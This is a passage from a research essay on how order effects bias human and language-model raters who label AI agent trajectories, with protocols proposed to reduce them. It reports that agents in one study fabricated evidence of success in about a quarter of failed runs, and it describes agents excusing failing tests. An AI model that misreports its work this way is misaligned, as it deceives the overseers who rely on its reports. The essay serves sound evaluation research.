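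When sensitivity falls by a fifth at each step, the rater has almost stopped responding by step 19, so the late error barely changes the rating. The early error still lowers the rating a lot, and the good steps that follow do less and less to raise it again. The late error lowers the final rating more than the early one only when sensitivity falls by less than about 7% per step.

If the rater calls a run a success when the final belief is above 0.5, the label changes too. With constant sensitivity, the run with the early error passes and the run with the late error fails. If sensitivity declines by 20% per step, the labels are reversed.

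The last row uses the same 20% decline but applies it once per phase, with the 20 steps divided into four phases of five. This change turns primacy back into recency.

None of these numbers is the right answer. If the steps were independent pieces of evidence, each with the strength it has at a belief of 0.5, Bayes' rule would give about 0.92 in both cases. But steps in a real run are not independent, and some errors ruin a run no matter how many good steps surround them. A rater who knows that the agent deleted the only copy of a file should rate the run a failure whether the deletion happened at step 2 or step 19.

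### Predictions from the other accounts

The other accounts also make predictions about raters who watch a trajectory and label it at the end. All the entries below are predictions.

| Account | What the rater does | Predicted order effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memory-based judgment | Labels the run from recall, without looking back | Recency, weaker after a distracting delay |
| Need for closure | Settles on an early impression, more so when tired or hurried | Primacy |
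| Leaky accumulation | Loses part of the earlier evidence with each new item | Recency |
| Bounded accumulation | Stops reading closely once convinced | Primacy |
| Reinterpretation | Reads unclear later steps in light of earlier ones | Primacy |
| Updating for a changing state | Asks what condition the task is in now | Recency, which may be correct |
| Quantum probability | Gives a verdict partway through | Either, depending on the belief before the verdict |

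Raters seem especially likely to reinterpret evidence when the agent explains its own actions. If a test fails late in a run that has gone well, a rater may accept the agent's claim that the test is unreliable, though the same claim would sound like an excuse after a string of errors. Patriot officers showed a similar primacy effect when they could explain away the latest conflicting information.

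Raters who stop weighing evidence once they reach a bound could reject many good runs. A rater who sees a serious error early, decides that the run has failed and skims the rest will miss any repair. Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of successful runs recovered from at least one error.

These processes can also occur together, and a rater who keeps looking back at the record may not fit any of them.

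### Why late steps may deserve more weight

Recency in these ratings would sometimes be reasonable, because the end of a run often shows what the earlier steps achieved. In half of the failed runs in Zhao and colleagues' study, the agent had made the decisive error, the one that determined the failure, by step 7. The first visible sign of failure typically came around step 16. In one run, the agent tried to enter a directory at step 2 and didn't notice that the command had failed. It then built a whole website in the wrong place, and no error message appeared until step 23. A rater could reasonably learn little from step 2 of this run and a lot from step 23.

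Early trouble is also very weak evidence of how a run will end, since visible error signals appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. The agent's response to those signals is more informative. In 92% of successful runs, the agent responded to at least one signal while recovery was still possible, compared with 37% of failed runs. Taken alone, such a response raises the odds of success by a factor of about 2.5.

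Zhao and colleagues also had a language model read only the beginning of a run and predict whether it was already unrecoverable. Even when given the task's requirements, the model identified only 29% of the runs that were already unrecoverable.

The last screen, by contrast, reveals a lot about whether a run succeeded. Wang and colleagues compared several ways of using language models as raters. One method showed the model only the last screenshot and a text description of that screen, and it labeled 76% to 84% of the runs correctly, depending on the model. Always answering "success" would have been right 53% of the time. A method that showed up to 48 screenshots from the whole run labeled 85% to 91% correctly. On average, the last-screen method achieved about three-quarters of the 48-screenshot method's improvement over always answering "success", although the two methods also used different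 instructions.

But the end of a run can mislead raters. In 26% of the failed runs in Zhao and colleagues' study, the agent fabricated evidence of success, usually at or after the point where the run became unrecoverable. A rater with a strong recency effect would be easy to fool in these runs.

In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) inserted single faults into correct runs by a simulated customer-support agent. A language model that saw only the customer's request and the final reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with four types of fault. Because these faults had left the reply unchanged, the model flagged clean runs at the same rate, so it had not detected the faults. When the same model had to check each step, it flagged every fault of these types and none of 100 clean runs.

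People may also respond to a late display of regret. In one task in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), average trust in a robot rose to 76.5 after a success, fell to 57.0 after a failure, and recovered to 65.6 when the robot showed a sad face and apologized. This suggests that an apologetic final message could improve a rating, but it isn't evidence of an order effect because every participant saw the success first.

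### Moving a matched error

The order-reversal design doesn't carry over easily to trajectories, because their steps can't be freely reordered. An agent can't edit a file before opening it, and a run that ends with a passing test means something different from a run that begins with one. Comparing natural runs that have early errors with ones that have late errors doesn't work either. Late errors leave less time for repair, for example, and may be different kinds of error.

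A better test would change only where an error occurs in the trajectory. Suppose an agent copies 20 receipts into a spreadsheet and enters one amount wrong. Researchers could make two versions of the run, with the same mistake on the second receipt in one and on the nineteenth in the other. The receipts don't depend on each other, so the rest of the run can stay the same, and both finished spreadsheets are equally wrong. Each human rater would see only one version. A recency effect would produce more "failure" labels for the late error, and a primacy effect would produce more for the early one.

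In Mohammadi's design, each faulty run has a clean parent, the same run without the fault, which serves as a control. If raters reject the faulty versions no more often than the clean parent, they haven't noticed the error, and we can't infer anything about how they weigh it from the lack of a difference between positions.

The error would have to be equally visible in both versions. If a warning appears right after the late mistake but ten steps after the early one, the test compares two kinds of evidence. The researchers should also record which steps each rater opened, because a rater who never reached the nineteenth receipt would show primacy, and so would one who saw the mistake but gave it little weight.

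Whether a mistake's position should affect a rating also depends on the question raters answer. The two spreadsheets are equally wrong, so the position should not affect a rating of task success. It might reasonably affect a rating of the agent's carefulness, because an agent that makes a mistake on the second receipt has 18 more chances to notice it.

The test would need a fairly large sample. If 50% of raters reject one version and 60% reject the other, researchers need about 390 ratings of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if the same people rate several runs. They also need many different runs, since an effect in one spreadsheet might come from something unusual about the second receipt.

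This design works best for tasks with interchangeable parts, so it can't cover every kind of trajectory. The steps in debugging a program, for example, can rarely be reordered. Testing raters on receipts would still show whether order affects their judgments when nothing about the task justifies it.

### People who judge an AI from successive outcomes

The closest evidence from people comes from experiments in which they see an AI succeed or fail several times. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people worked with a simulated AI on grammar (where the AI was right 30% of the time), travel planning (60%) and questions about pictures (90%). Each task had ten rounds. In each round, participants chose whether to let the AI answer, learned whether it was right, and estimated the chance that its next answer would be right.

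Participants in the study responded step-by-step to mixed evidence. They revised their estimates in the right direction, but by only about half as much as Bayes' rule required given their own starting beliefs. The AI's errors came at random points, and the study did not compare early errors with late ones.

Participants also carried beliefs from one task to the next. When someone's final estimate in one task was 10 points higher, their first estimate in the next was 3 to 4 points higher, although the AI's accuracy differed between tasks. A rater who labels many runs by the same agent may likewise begin each one with an opinion from the last, which would be an effect of the order of the trajectories rather than the order of steps within one.

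The average revision hides how often people did not revise at all. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalyzed the same data in *The Belief Update Gate* and found that 67% of the reports did not change after the participant saw the outcome. When reports did change, the revisions were on average about 95% of what Bayes' rule required. This figure leaves out every case in which people failed to respond, so it doesn't show that they are nearly perfect learners.

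Henckel, Menzies and colleagues (2021) found something similar in an earlier urn experiment, reported in *Belief adjustment*. They showed 245 students a series of draws from one of two urns. The students changed their stated beliefs about half the time, and those changes were about 80% of the Bayesian amount. Offering them an unpaid counting task on the side made them change their beliefs less often and by less. A rater who checks messages during a long run might do the same.

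The 20-step example becomes more complicated when raters leave their ratings unchanged. People were more likely to change their reports when the outcome was far from what they expected. Suppose a rater ignores the small good steps and responds only to the error. The belief then falls from 0.5 to 0.2 and stays there, wherever the error occurs, so the order effect disappears. But a rater's belief can also shift a little without the report changing, since people may not bother to move a slider by two points. In that case, the final label could still show an order effect that doesn't appear in the step-by-step ratings.

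The reanalysis also offers weak evidence about how fast sensitivity declines. About 37% of reports changed in each of the first three rounds, and between 29% and 33% in the later ones. If sensitivity fell at that pace, it would drop by only two or three percent per step, and the 20-step example would still give recency. The comparison is loose because these figures measure how often reports changed, not by how much, and Biswas and colleagues caution that time was confounded with the feedback and beliefs of each round.

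*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) reports a closer test of order, in two experiments with 713 people in total. Participants saw blurred photographs in which an AI had supposedly drawn a box around a face, and had six seconds to accept the box or move it. In the first experiment, 359 people each saw 40 images. The AI was right 60% of the time overall, but for some participants its accuracy rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second, and for others it fell from 80% to 40%.

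The order had a small effect on how closely participants' boxes matched the AI's, but it did not affect their final ratings of the AI's accuracy and trustworthiness. In the second experiment, where the change came between two sessions, the order did not affect agreement with the AI. The final ratings showed neither primacy nor recency, and they are the closest measure to an overall label given after a long series.

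The first experiment found no order effect, but with about 119 people in each group, it could easily have missed one smaller than a third of a standard deviation. Both halves also contained right and wrong boxes, which should produce a smaller order effect than putting all the errors at one end. And the 40 images were unrelated, whereas each step of a trajectory can build on, repair or ruin what came before.

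Other studies of how people judge machines disagree about order effects. Pesenti and colleagues describe work by Nourani and colleagues (2021) in which people who saw an AI succeed early came to rely on it too much, while those who saw early errors underestimated it, which looks like primacy. Participants chose which items to inspect, so an early impression could also have affected what they looked at next. *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026), however, cites a 2024 conference paper whose title refers to a recency bias in how people judge a robot's competence from its past performance.

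### Evidence order in language models that act as raters

Language models do much of the rating, and they are easier to test for order effects. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) tested them on biological hypotheses with ten pieces of evidence each. One piece was strong and favorable, and the other nine were neutral. The researchers put the strong piece in position 1, 4, 7 or 10, kept the others in the same order, and asked for the probability that the hypothesis was true.

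The table shows how much higher the answer was when the strong piece of evidence came first than when it came later. The effects are in decibans, a unit of log-odds, and the last column converts them into percentage points for a belief near 50%. Ibis0 is a set of models the researchers trained from Qwen3.

| Language model | Effect of coming first (decibans) | Near 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ibis0, classifier version | +1.01 | +5.8 points |
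| Qwen3, answering immediately | +0.69 | +4.0 points |
| Qwen3, reasoning first | +0.20 | +1.2 points |
| Ibis0, answering immediately | +0.18 | +1.0 point |
| GPT-5.6-sol | −0.03 | −0.2 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.27 | −1.6 points |
| Ibis0, reasoning first | −0.27 | −1.6 points |

Four of the models showed primacy and two showed slight recency. The effect for GPT-5.6-sol was indistinguishable from zero. When Qwen3 and Ibis0 wrote out their reasoning before answering, the effect shifted about half a deciban toward recency. The classifier was the most accurate forecaster in the study but also had the largest order effect, so a forecaster with good overall accuracy can still have one.

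In the belief-adjustment model, primacy here would suggest falling sensitivity, and recency would suggest averaging. Either result would show only that language models' answers have a similar pattern, not that the models work in this way. The experiment doesn't test the contrast effect, which requires mixed evidence.

Experiments with other tasks point in both directions:

- *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found recency in every model it tested on arithmetic.
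- In *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (2026), models relied more on whichever claim came right before the question.
- *Lost at the End* (2026) found strong primacy when models answered questions about images with the help of retrieved material. They did 16 to 26 percentage points better when the useful item came first than when it came last.
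- In *Elicitation Matters* (2026), models ended with different estimates after the same observations in different orders, while a standard statistical method gave the same result each time.

The direction of the order effect seems to depend on the model, the task and whether the model reasons before it answers, so no one can assume it for a new model rater.

Studies of language models that rate whole trajectories show that they are less accurate on long ones, but the studies don't isolate the effect of order. In *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), accuracy was fairly stable for trajectories under 4,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) but dropped sharply above 32,000, where several raters did worse than chance. Missing evidence anywhere in the trajectory could cause such a drop.

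*AgentProcessBench* (2026) found that, in the longest quarter of its trajectories, models had more trouble locating the first error than judging individual steps. Neglect of the early steps could explain this, but so could the number of correct judgments needed to locate the first error. To identify step 7 as the first error, a rater must judge all seven steps correctly. If it judges each step correctly 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it succeeds about 70% of the time. With 90% accuracy per step, it succeeds only about 48% of the time.

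*Aligning Agents via Planning* reports some rater errors that also look like order effects. When a user changed the request partway through, weaker raters often rewarded the agent for completing the original plan, as if the early instruction counted for more. But raters also tended to reward an agent for trying again after an error, even when it repeated the same failed call. Both mistakes could come from giving credit for visible activity, regardless of where it occurs in the trajectory.

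Information that raters receive before the first step can also affect their judgments. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested raters that could run their own checks. One rater confirmed that an agent had moved all 200 rows of a database correctly, but failed the run because of a false note about a problem, supposedly from an expert. The score was 0.70, compared with 0.99 without the note.

In the belief-adjustment model, such a note can count as a lower starting belief. In the 20-step example, starting at 0.2 instead of 0.5 lowers the final belief by less than 0.02 if sensitivity stays constant, because the updates remove most of the initial difference. If sensitivity falls by 20% per step, the same change lowers the final belief by 0.10 to 0.18. A large effect from an early note in a long run would therefore be consistent with falling sensitivity, but it could also occur because the rater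 keeps treating the note as evidence throughout.

Some model raters don't carry a verdict through the run. In *Counsel* (2026), the rater judges each step using only what the agent knew at that point, without seeing later steps or its own earlier verdicts. Those verdicts therefore can't anchor the rater, but earlier events in the run can still affect how it interprets the current step.

*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a rater's error rate can depend on the trajectories it reads, so a rate measured on one agent's runs may not hold for another's. Its planned next step is a preregistered test of trajectory length with working model raters. A test of the fault's position would be easy to add, because software like Mohammadi's could insert the same fault early in one copy of a run and late in another. A model rater could judge the two copies in separate sessions without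 remembering the first, whereas a human rater would probably recognize the second.

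## Labeling procedures that reduce order effects

A rater can see a run for the first time only once, so a labeling procedure has to limit order effects within that viewing or spread the viewing over several raters. No published study appears to have measured whether any procedure reduces order effects in labeling agent trajectories. The evidence that these procedures work comes mostly from studies of jurors, auditors and other people who make judgments. Recent studies of trajectory labeling show what resources the procedures would require and how well raters agree.

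### Time and agreement

Labeling one run can take minutes or days, depending on what the labelers are asked. In *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), reviewers spent 8 to 12 minutes per run looking for hallucinations by industrial agents. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), three experts took 84 hours to identify the agent and step responsible for each of 184 failures, or about 27 minutes per failure. For *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), people labeled every step of agents' work on 305 computer tasks, spending 5 to 20 hours on each task.

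Agreement also depends on what annotators are asked. The *OSWorld-Pro* annotators recorded which subgoal each step served, whether the subgoal was feasible, and whether the step advanced or completed it. Their agreement with independent reviewers, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect), was between 0.85 and 0.99.

Finding the one step that ruined a run is harder. In *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) had computer science students do this for failed runs averaging 156 steps. In 310 comparisons between two students, the pair chose the same step only 40% of the time and steps more than 20 apart 38% of the time. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), kappa for the critical step was 0.91 on one set of runs but 0.67 on another with longer runs and more code.

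These tasks differ in many ways, but small questions about individual steps seem to give more reliable labels than one large question about the whole run.

### Stating the question and criteria first

Raters should know all the criteria before they see the first step. A rater who learns only at the end that carefulness counts has to judge it from memory. The question should also specify the period it covers. Raters can reasonably give late steps more weight when asked "Is the database correct now?", but not when asked "Did the agent follow the safety rules throughout?"

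Some projects already use rubrics written for each task. In *ClawTrack* (2026), three experts used such rubrics to score 50 turns on four dimensions, and their agreement was high (kappa = 0.87). The study had no comparison group without rubrics, so it is unclear how much the rubrics helped.

The Seventh Circuit Bar Association's *Seventh Circuit American Jury Project* (2008) tried something similar in 34 US trials, where judges explained the legal questions before the jurors heard any evidence. In 29 of the trials, the judge thought this improved the jurors' understanding. One juror wanted to see the verdict form at the start as well. The project collected opinions but did not measure order effects.

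A rubric takes time to write, and it can make raters overlook problems it doesn't list. To catch those problems, it should include an open question about anything else that went wrong. The order of the questions also matters. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) cites an experiment in which annotators called 40.0% of tweets offensive when they answered two questions on one screen, but 33.8% under a different arrangement.

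A rater who knows the criteria can still settle on an opinion early. Raters are also better off not knowing some things in advance, especially another rater's verdict. The labeling screen in *CUADebug* (2026) included a model's guess about the root cause. Zhao and colleagues gave their annotators a full draft by Claude Opus 4.6, which saved work on more than 63,000 steps but could also have anchored the annotators' judgments. The reviewers in *Beyond Final Answers* labeled each run independently before recording whether they agreed with the model.

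### Why running ratings are no simple cure

Raters who make up their minds too early will respond to late evidence if they are asked for a new overall rating after every segment, but the belief-adjustment model predicts that they will then give that evidence too much weight.

Suppose a run has six segments, three worth 0.8 and three worth 0.2. One rater anchors on the first segment and adjusts halfway toward the average of the others. Another starts at 0.5 and moves 30% of the way toward each new segment. A third procedure averages separate scores for the six segments.

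| Procedure | Good segments first | Good segments last | Order effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One rating at the end | 0.62 | 0.38 | Primacy of 0.24 |
| Running ratings | 0.37 | 0.63 | Recency of 0.26 |
| Average of separate scores | 0.50 | 0.50 | None |

Here, running ratings replace primacy with an equally large recency effect. Rating can also change the rater's later beliefs. An extra rating halfway through increased recency in the Polish legal cases, while frequent judgments made people stick to their first opinion in Yearsley and Pothos's experiment.

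Running ratings are still useful for finding where raters change their minds, but the last rating shouldn't automatically become the label.

Labeling errors in sequence is a milder version of the same procedure. In *TRAIL* (2025), annotators went through each run in order, marked the errors, and then rated the whole run on qualities such as security and reliability. They did not keep a running verdict, but they probably remembered the last errors they marked best when they gave the overall ratings.

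### Scoring segments separately

Raters can score each segment on its own, and a fixed rule can then combine the scores into a label. If the rule doesn't depend on position, it gives early and late segments equal weight. A rater's opinion of one segment can still affect the next score, so it helps to vary the order or mix segments from different runs.

The choice of rule greatly affects a run's score. If a run has ten segments and each has a 95% chance of being correct, the expected average is 95%. But if the rule requires all ten to be correct, and their errors are independent, the run has only about a 60% chance of passing. Averaging can also hide a serious failure, because a run with nine good segments and one that deletes a customer's data still scores 90%.

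Wang and colleagues count an *OSWorld-Pro* subgoal as completed if at least one step completed it, and score the run by the share of subgoals completed. The step's position in the run doesn't affect the score, but an agent would also get credit for a subgoal it completed and later undid. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) discusses the opposite problem, in which a harmless formatting slip lowers the score of a sound run, and suggests weighting errors by severity. Researchers should choose a scoring rule before they see the scores.

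The main drawback is lost context. In one run from *LongRCA Bench*, an agent planning a trip mistook nightly lodging prices for the total price of two nights. In later steps, it checked the budget and corrected an unrelated mistake, but kept the wrong lodging total. A rater who saw only those later steps might consider them careful.

Good steps can also look wrong to a labeler who hasn't seen the rest of the run. In one example from *Counsel*, a model that saw only the earlier part of a coding run reported a reasonable intermediate step as an error. A human who could see the whole run rejected the report. In *OSWorld-Pro*, a subgoal could look impossible until the agent found the right menu option.

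One solution is to give each segment a context card that describes, in a few lines, the state of the task when the segment begins. For the travel budget, the card would include the lodging total and the step it came from, but not whether the total was right. Raters could also open earlier steps when a segment depends on them. The cards take time to prepare and bring back some influence from earlier events, but raters should have the earlier facts they need.

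Someone must also decide where each segment begins. *Annotrace* notes that ordinary text-labeling tools do not recognize steps or tool calls. Its software divided one set of runs into the same 235 units that researchers had marked by hand.

### A timeline and the example of interim jury summaries

A timeline with one line per segment, linked to the original steps, lets labelers rely less on memory. The students who labeled runs for Zhang and colleagues' *LongRCA Bench* had a similar aid, factual summaries written by a language model to help them navigate. The model did not judge what had caused the failure, and the students had to support every label with evidence from the original record.

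Participants in the bead experiments and one group of auditors showed recency even though they had all the evidence in front of them, so raters should have to use the timeline rather than just have it available. For example, they could reopen an early, a middle and a late segment before they answer.

The wording of a summary can create a bias of its own. Spottswood's *Ordering Proof* (2015) describes an experiment by Pyszczynski and Wrightsman in which mock jurors all received the same evidence but tended to side with whichever party gave the first extensive opening statement. Spottswood proposes that a neutral person open the trial instead, explaining which facts the parties agree on and which they dispute. The agent's own final report is a poor substitute for a neutral summary because it may describe a failed run as a success.

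Courts have tried repeating information during long trials. Susman and Jolly (2016), in *An Empirical Study on Jury Trial Innovations*, review several such practices, including interim arguments, in which lawyers explain or summarize evidence partway through the trial. Spottswood reports that Kassin and Wrightsman suggested in 1988 that interim summaries might reduce bias caused by the order of evidence.

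The Seventh Circuit Bar Association tested these statements in 17 trials. It recommended limiting each side's total time, allowing no replies to the other side's statements, and giving each side ten minutes a week to review the evidence or preview what was coming. More than 85% of the judges who allowed the statements would do so again. Jurors rated the statements an average of 4.7 out of 7 both for helping them understand the evidence and for helping them recall it.

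These results can't show whether the summaries reduced order effects, and judges who agreed to try them may have liked the idea already. But the procedure lets jurors hear the early evidence again without having to announce a verdict, and that feature is worth copying. A rater could likewise get a factual summary every 25 steps without being asked for a rating. The summary should be neutral, unlike the lawyers' statements.

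### A second pass from a different starting point

A second pass lets the rater weigh evidence they neglected on the first. It works best if the rater starts somewhere else, such as at the final result, and traces the work backward. Ashton and Kennedy's self-review procedure eliminated recency effects in auditors, but nobody seems to have tested a backward pass on trajectories.

The forward and backward passes have to be fairly independent for averaging to cancel recency. Suppose recency raises a rating by 10 points on the forward pass and would lower an independent rating by 10 on the backward pass. Averaging two independent ratings removes the error. If the second rating instead falls halfway between the first and what an independent rating would have been, the average is still 5 points too high.

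Software should hide the first label during the second pass. Raters could also look for the best case against their first conclusion. Spottswood cites a 1984 study by Lord, Lepper and Preston in which considering the opposite reduced some forms of confirmation bias.

Reviewing existing labels may not provide a sufficiently independent check. In *TRAIL*, annotators needed 30 to 40 minutes per run, and four rounds of checking added another 80 minutes. In the runs sampled for review, the reviewers changed only about 5% of the steps. The original labels may have been good, or the reviewers may have anchored on them. For *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang and colleagues had each reviewer label the task before seeing the annotator's work, and the software then highlighted the differences. This roughly doubles the work, but agreement is stronger evidence that a label is right when neither person has seen the other's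 answer.

### Written reasons announced in advance

Raters who must explain their labels should know this before they start, because Tetlock found that telling people this only after they had seen the evidence did not reduce primacy. Having to give reasons should make raters pay attention for longer and look again at early steps, as documentation seems to do for auditors.

Asking raters to think harder is not enough to prevent order effects. Spottswood describes an experiment by Kassin, Reddy and Tulloch in which mock jurors watched an ambiguous police interrogation between the two sides' arguments. Jurors who enjoy difficult thinking tended to side with whoever spoke first, and the others with whoever spoke last. A rater who thinks hard may just find better arguments for their first impression.

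The form should therefore ask for specific evidence. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, annotators had to cite the steps that supported each label. To reduce order effects, the form could also ask for the strongest evidence against the label and for a relevant step from each third of the run. If one third contains nothing relevant, raters should be able to say so, or they may give weight to trivial details.

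Someone also has to read the reasons annotators give for their labels, because *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* found cases in *TRAIL* where an annotator's justification contradicted the text they had marked.

It also helps if raters report their confidence. In Zhang and colleagues' 2025 study of 184 failures, the experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first labels. They discussed those cases until everyone was persuaded, then checked one another's remaining work.

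### Shorter sessions

Tired students showed more primacy than rested ones in Webster and colleagues' experiment, so shorter sessions should mainly reduce primacy. The evidence from labeling work is indirect. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people who labeled the sentiment of texts in batches. On average, they gave the same label about 1.4 to 1.5 times in a row at first and 1.7 to 1.9 times by the last batches, when agreement had also fallen. This looks like fatigue, though later batches may also have contained more texts of the same kind.

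Raters can easily take breaks between half-hour runs, but a run that takes 5 to 20 hours needs breaks in the middle, and a rater who returns the next day may remember an opinion better than the reasons for it. The rater should stop after scoring a segment and use the timeline to resume. A break just before the final label may weaken recency, but it doesn't help the rater recall evidence forgotten from early in the run.

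### Several raters and several orders

Adding raters reduces random error, but it doesn't reduce a bias they all share. Suppose recency adds 10 points to everyone's rating of a run, and individual ratings also vary randomly with a standard deviation of 20 points. The table gives the typical error of the average rating, assuming that opposite orders produce opposite biases:

| Number of raters | Everyone uses the same order | Half use the opposite order |
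| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 14 points | 10 points |
| 16 | 11 points | 5 points |

Spottswood mentions a similar idea for juries, which the legal scholar Heather Elliott suggested. Half the jurors would hear one side's case first, half would hear the other's first, and all of them would then decide together. Spottswood objects that this would greatly increase the cost of a live trial but accepts that it could work with video or transcripts. Agent trajectories are already recorded, so the objection mostly doesn't apply to them.

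Completely random orders would make many runs hard to follow, so raters can instead receive large blocks in different orders, with context cards. Using only a forward and a backward order is risky because the first and last blocks will still count too much if people give extra weight to both the beginning and the end. With four blocks and four raters, every block can appear once in every position.

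Raters should submit their labels before discussing them. In Wang and colleagues' study of smartphone agents, two to four students labeled each run independently and talked only when they disagreed. An article on JD Supra, a legal publishing site, suggests that late evidence may matter more when jurors discuss a case before deliberations.

### Correcting ratings afterwards

If researchers know how each rater weights different parts of a run, they can adjust the ratings. They first put known errors at random positions in otherwise sound runs and ask the rater to score each run from 0 to 100. A simple model of the score is

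score = c − (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ) + noise

Here c is the rater's usual score for a sound run, xₖ is the severity of the error in segment k (1 for the standard planted error, 0 for no error), and wₖ is the number of points the rater deducts for a standard error in that segment. The average score difference between sound runs and runs with an error in segment k estimates wₖ. Plotting these estimates by position gives the rater's temporal weighting curve.

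If position shouldn't matter, the correction replaces each weight with their average, w̄:

adjusted score = score + (w₁ − w̄)x₁ + … + (wₙ − w̄)xₙ

Suppose a rater gives sound runs 87 points and subtracts 12, 14, 18, 24 or 32 for an error in segment 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, respectively. The average deduction is 20. The correction lowers the score of a run with an error in the first segment from 75 to 67, and raises the score of a run with the same error in the last segment from 55 to 67.

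For real runs, the severities must come from another source, such as other raters who score each segment separately. If a rater ignores the last segment entirely, the correction for that segment comes only from the other raters' scores, so a large correction is a reason to change the procedure.

The estimates also take a lot of time. If scores for similar runs vary with a standard deviation of 15 points, 20 planted errors (four per position) would give an estimated rise in weight of 5 points per segment, with a standard error of about 2.4, assuming the curve is a straight line. At half an hour per run, those 20 runs would take each rater ten hours. Researchers could save time by combining each rater's results with the group average, at the risk of hiding unusual raters.

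The correction relies on several assumptions:

- Planted errors are equally harmful and equally visible at every position, as in the matched-error test, and raters treat them like natural errors.
- A rater's curve stays the same from day to day and for runs of different lengths.
- The costs of errors add up. The contrast effect contradicts this, because the same error costs more when the rater's opinion of the run is high.
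- The position of an error shouldn't affect the answer to the question.

For success-or-failure labels, researchers can use logistic regression instead, as in studies of moving dots. They would need more runs because each label carries less information than a score.

### A protocol for a 100-step trajectory

The following protocol combines these procedures, but nobody has tested the combination. In the example, an agent uses monthly spreadsheets to write an annual sales report. At step 31, it deletes rows that look like duplicates but are real sales. Its later checks compare the report only with the remaining rows, so they find nothing wrong.

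1. Write the question, the severity scale and the rule before anyone reads the run. Here the question is whether the report gives the correct annual total. Errors score 0 (none), 1 (minor), 2 (serious) or 3 (fatal), and the run fails if an error of 2 or 3 still affects the report at the end.
2. Have someone who won't rate the run divide it into eight segments at natural boundaries, hide the agent's name, and write a timeline and context cards. A second person checks them for opinions. The segments form four blocks: A (steps 1–24), B (25–50), C (51–77) and D (78–100).
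3. Tell four raters the criteria, and that they will have to give written reasons. Each rater scores the segments separately and gives no overall rating. Everyone may open earlier steps when a segment depends on them, and the software records which steps they open. The raters use these orders:

| Rater | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
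| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

4. Give each rater a break after two blocks. They cite the steps behind every score above 0.
5. Take the median score for each segment. In the example, the raters give the segment with step 31 scores of 2, 2, 2 and 0, so its median is 2. The segment with the agent's checks gets 0, because the checks look sound in isolation.
6. Ask two new raters to read the whole run with the timeline and the list of reported errors, but without the severity scores. One starts at the beginning and the other works backward from the report. They decide which errors still matter at the end and look for problems that no single segment reveals. Each submits a verdict, reasons and the strongest evidence against that verdict before seeing the other's. In the example, both find that the deleted sales are still missing from the total.
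7. Apply the rule. The sales report fails, although seven of its eight segments contain no serious error. If the two whole-run raters disagree, a third reads the run independently and decides.
8. Plant a known error at a random position in about one run in ten. Check whether segment raters miss more errors in the blocks they read first or last, and whether whole-run raters fail more runs with early errors or late ones. Adjust the verdicts only if a curve clearly isn't flat and the assumptions behind the correction are reasonable.

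If each of the six raters needs 45 minutes and the preparation takes an hour, labeling one run requires five and a half hours of work. That is too much for thousands of runs, but a team could apply the protocol to a random sample and compare the results with its ordinary labels. If the two sets of labels differ mainly on runs with errors near the beginning or the end, the ordinary labels probably contain an order effect.
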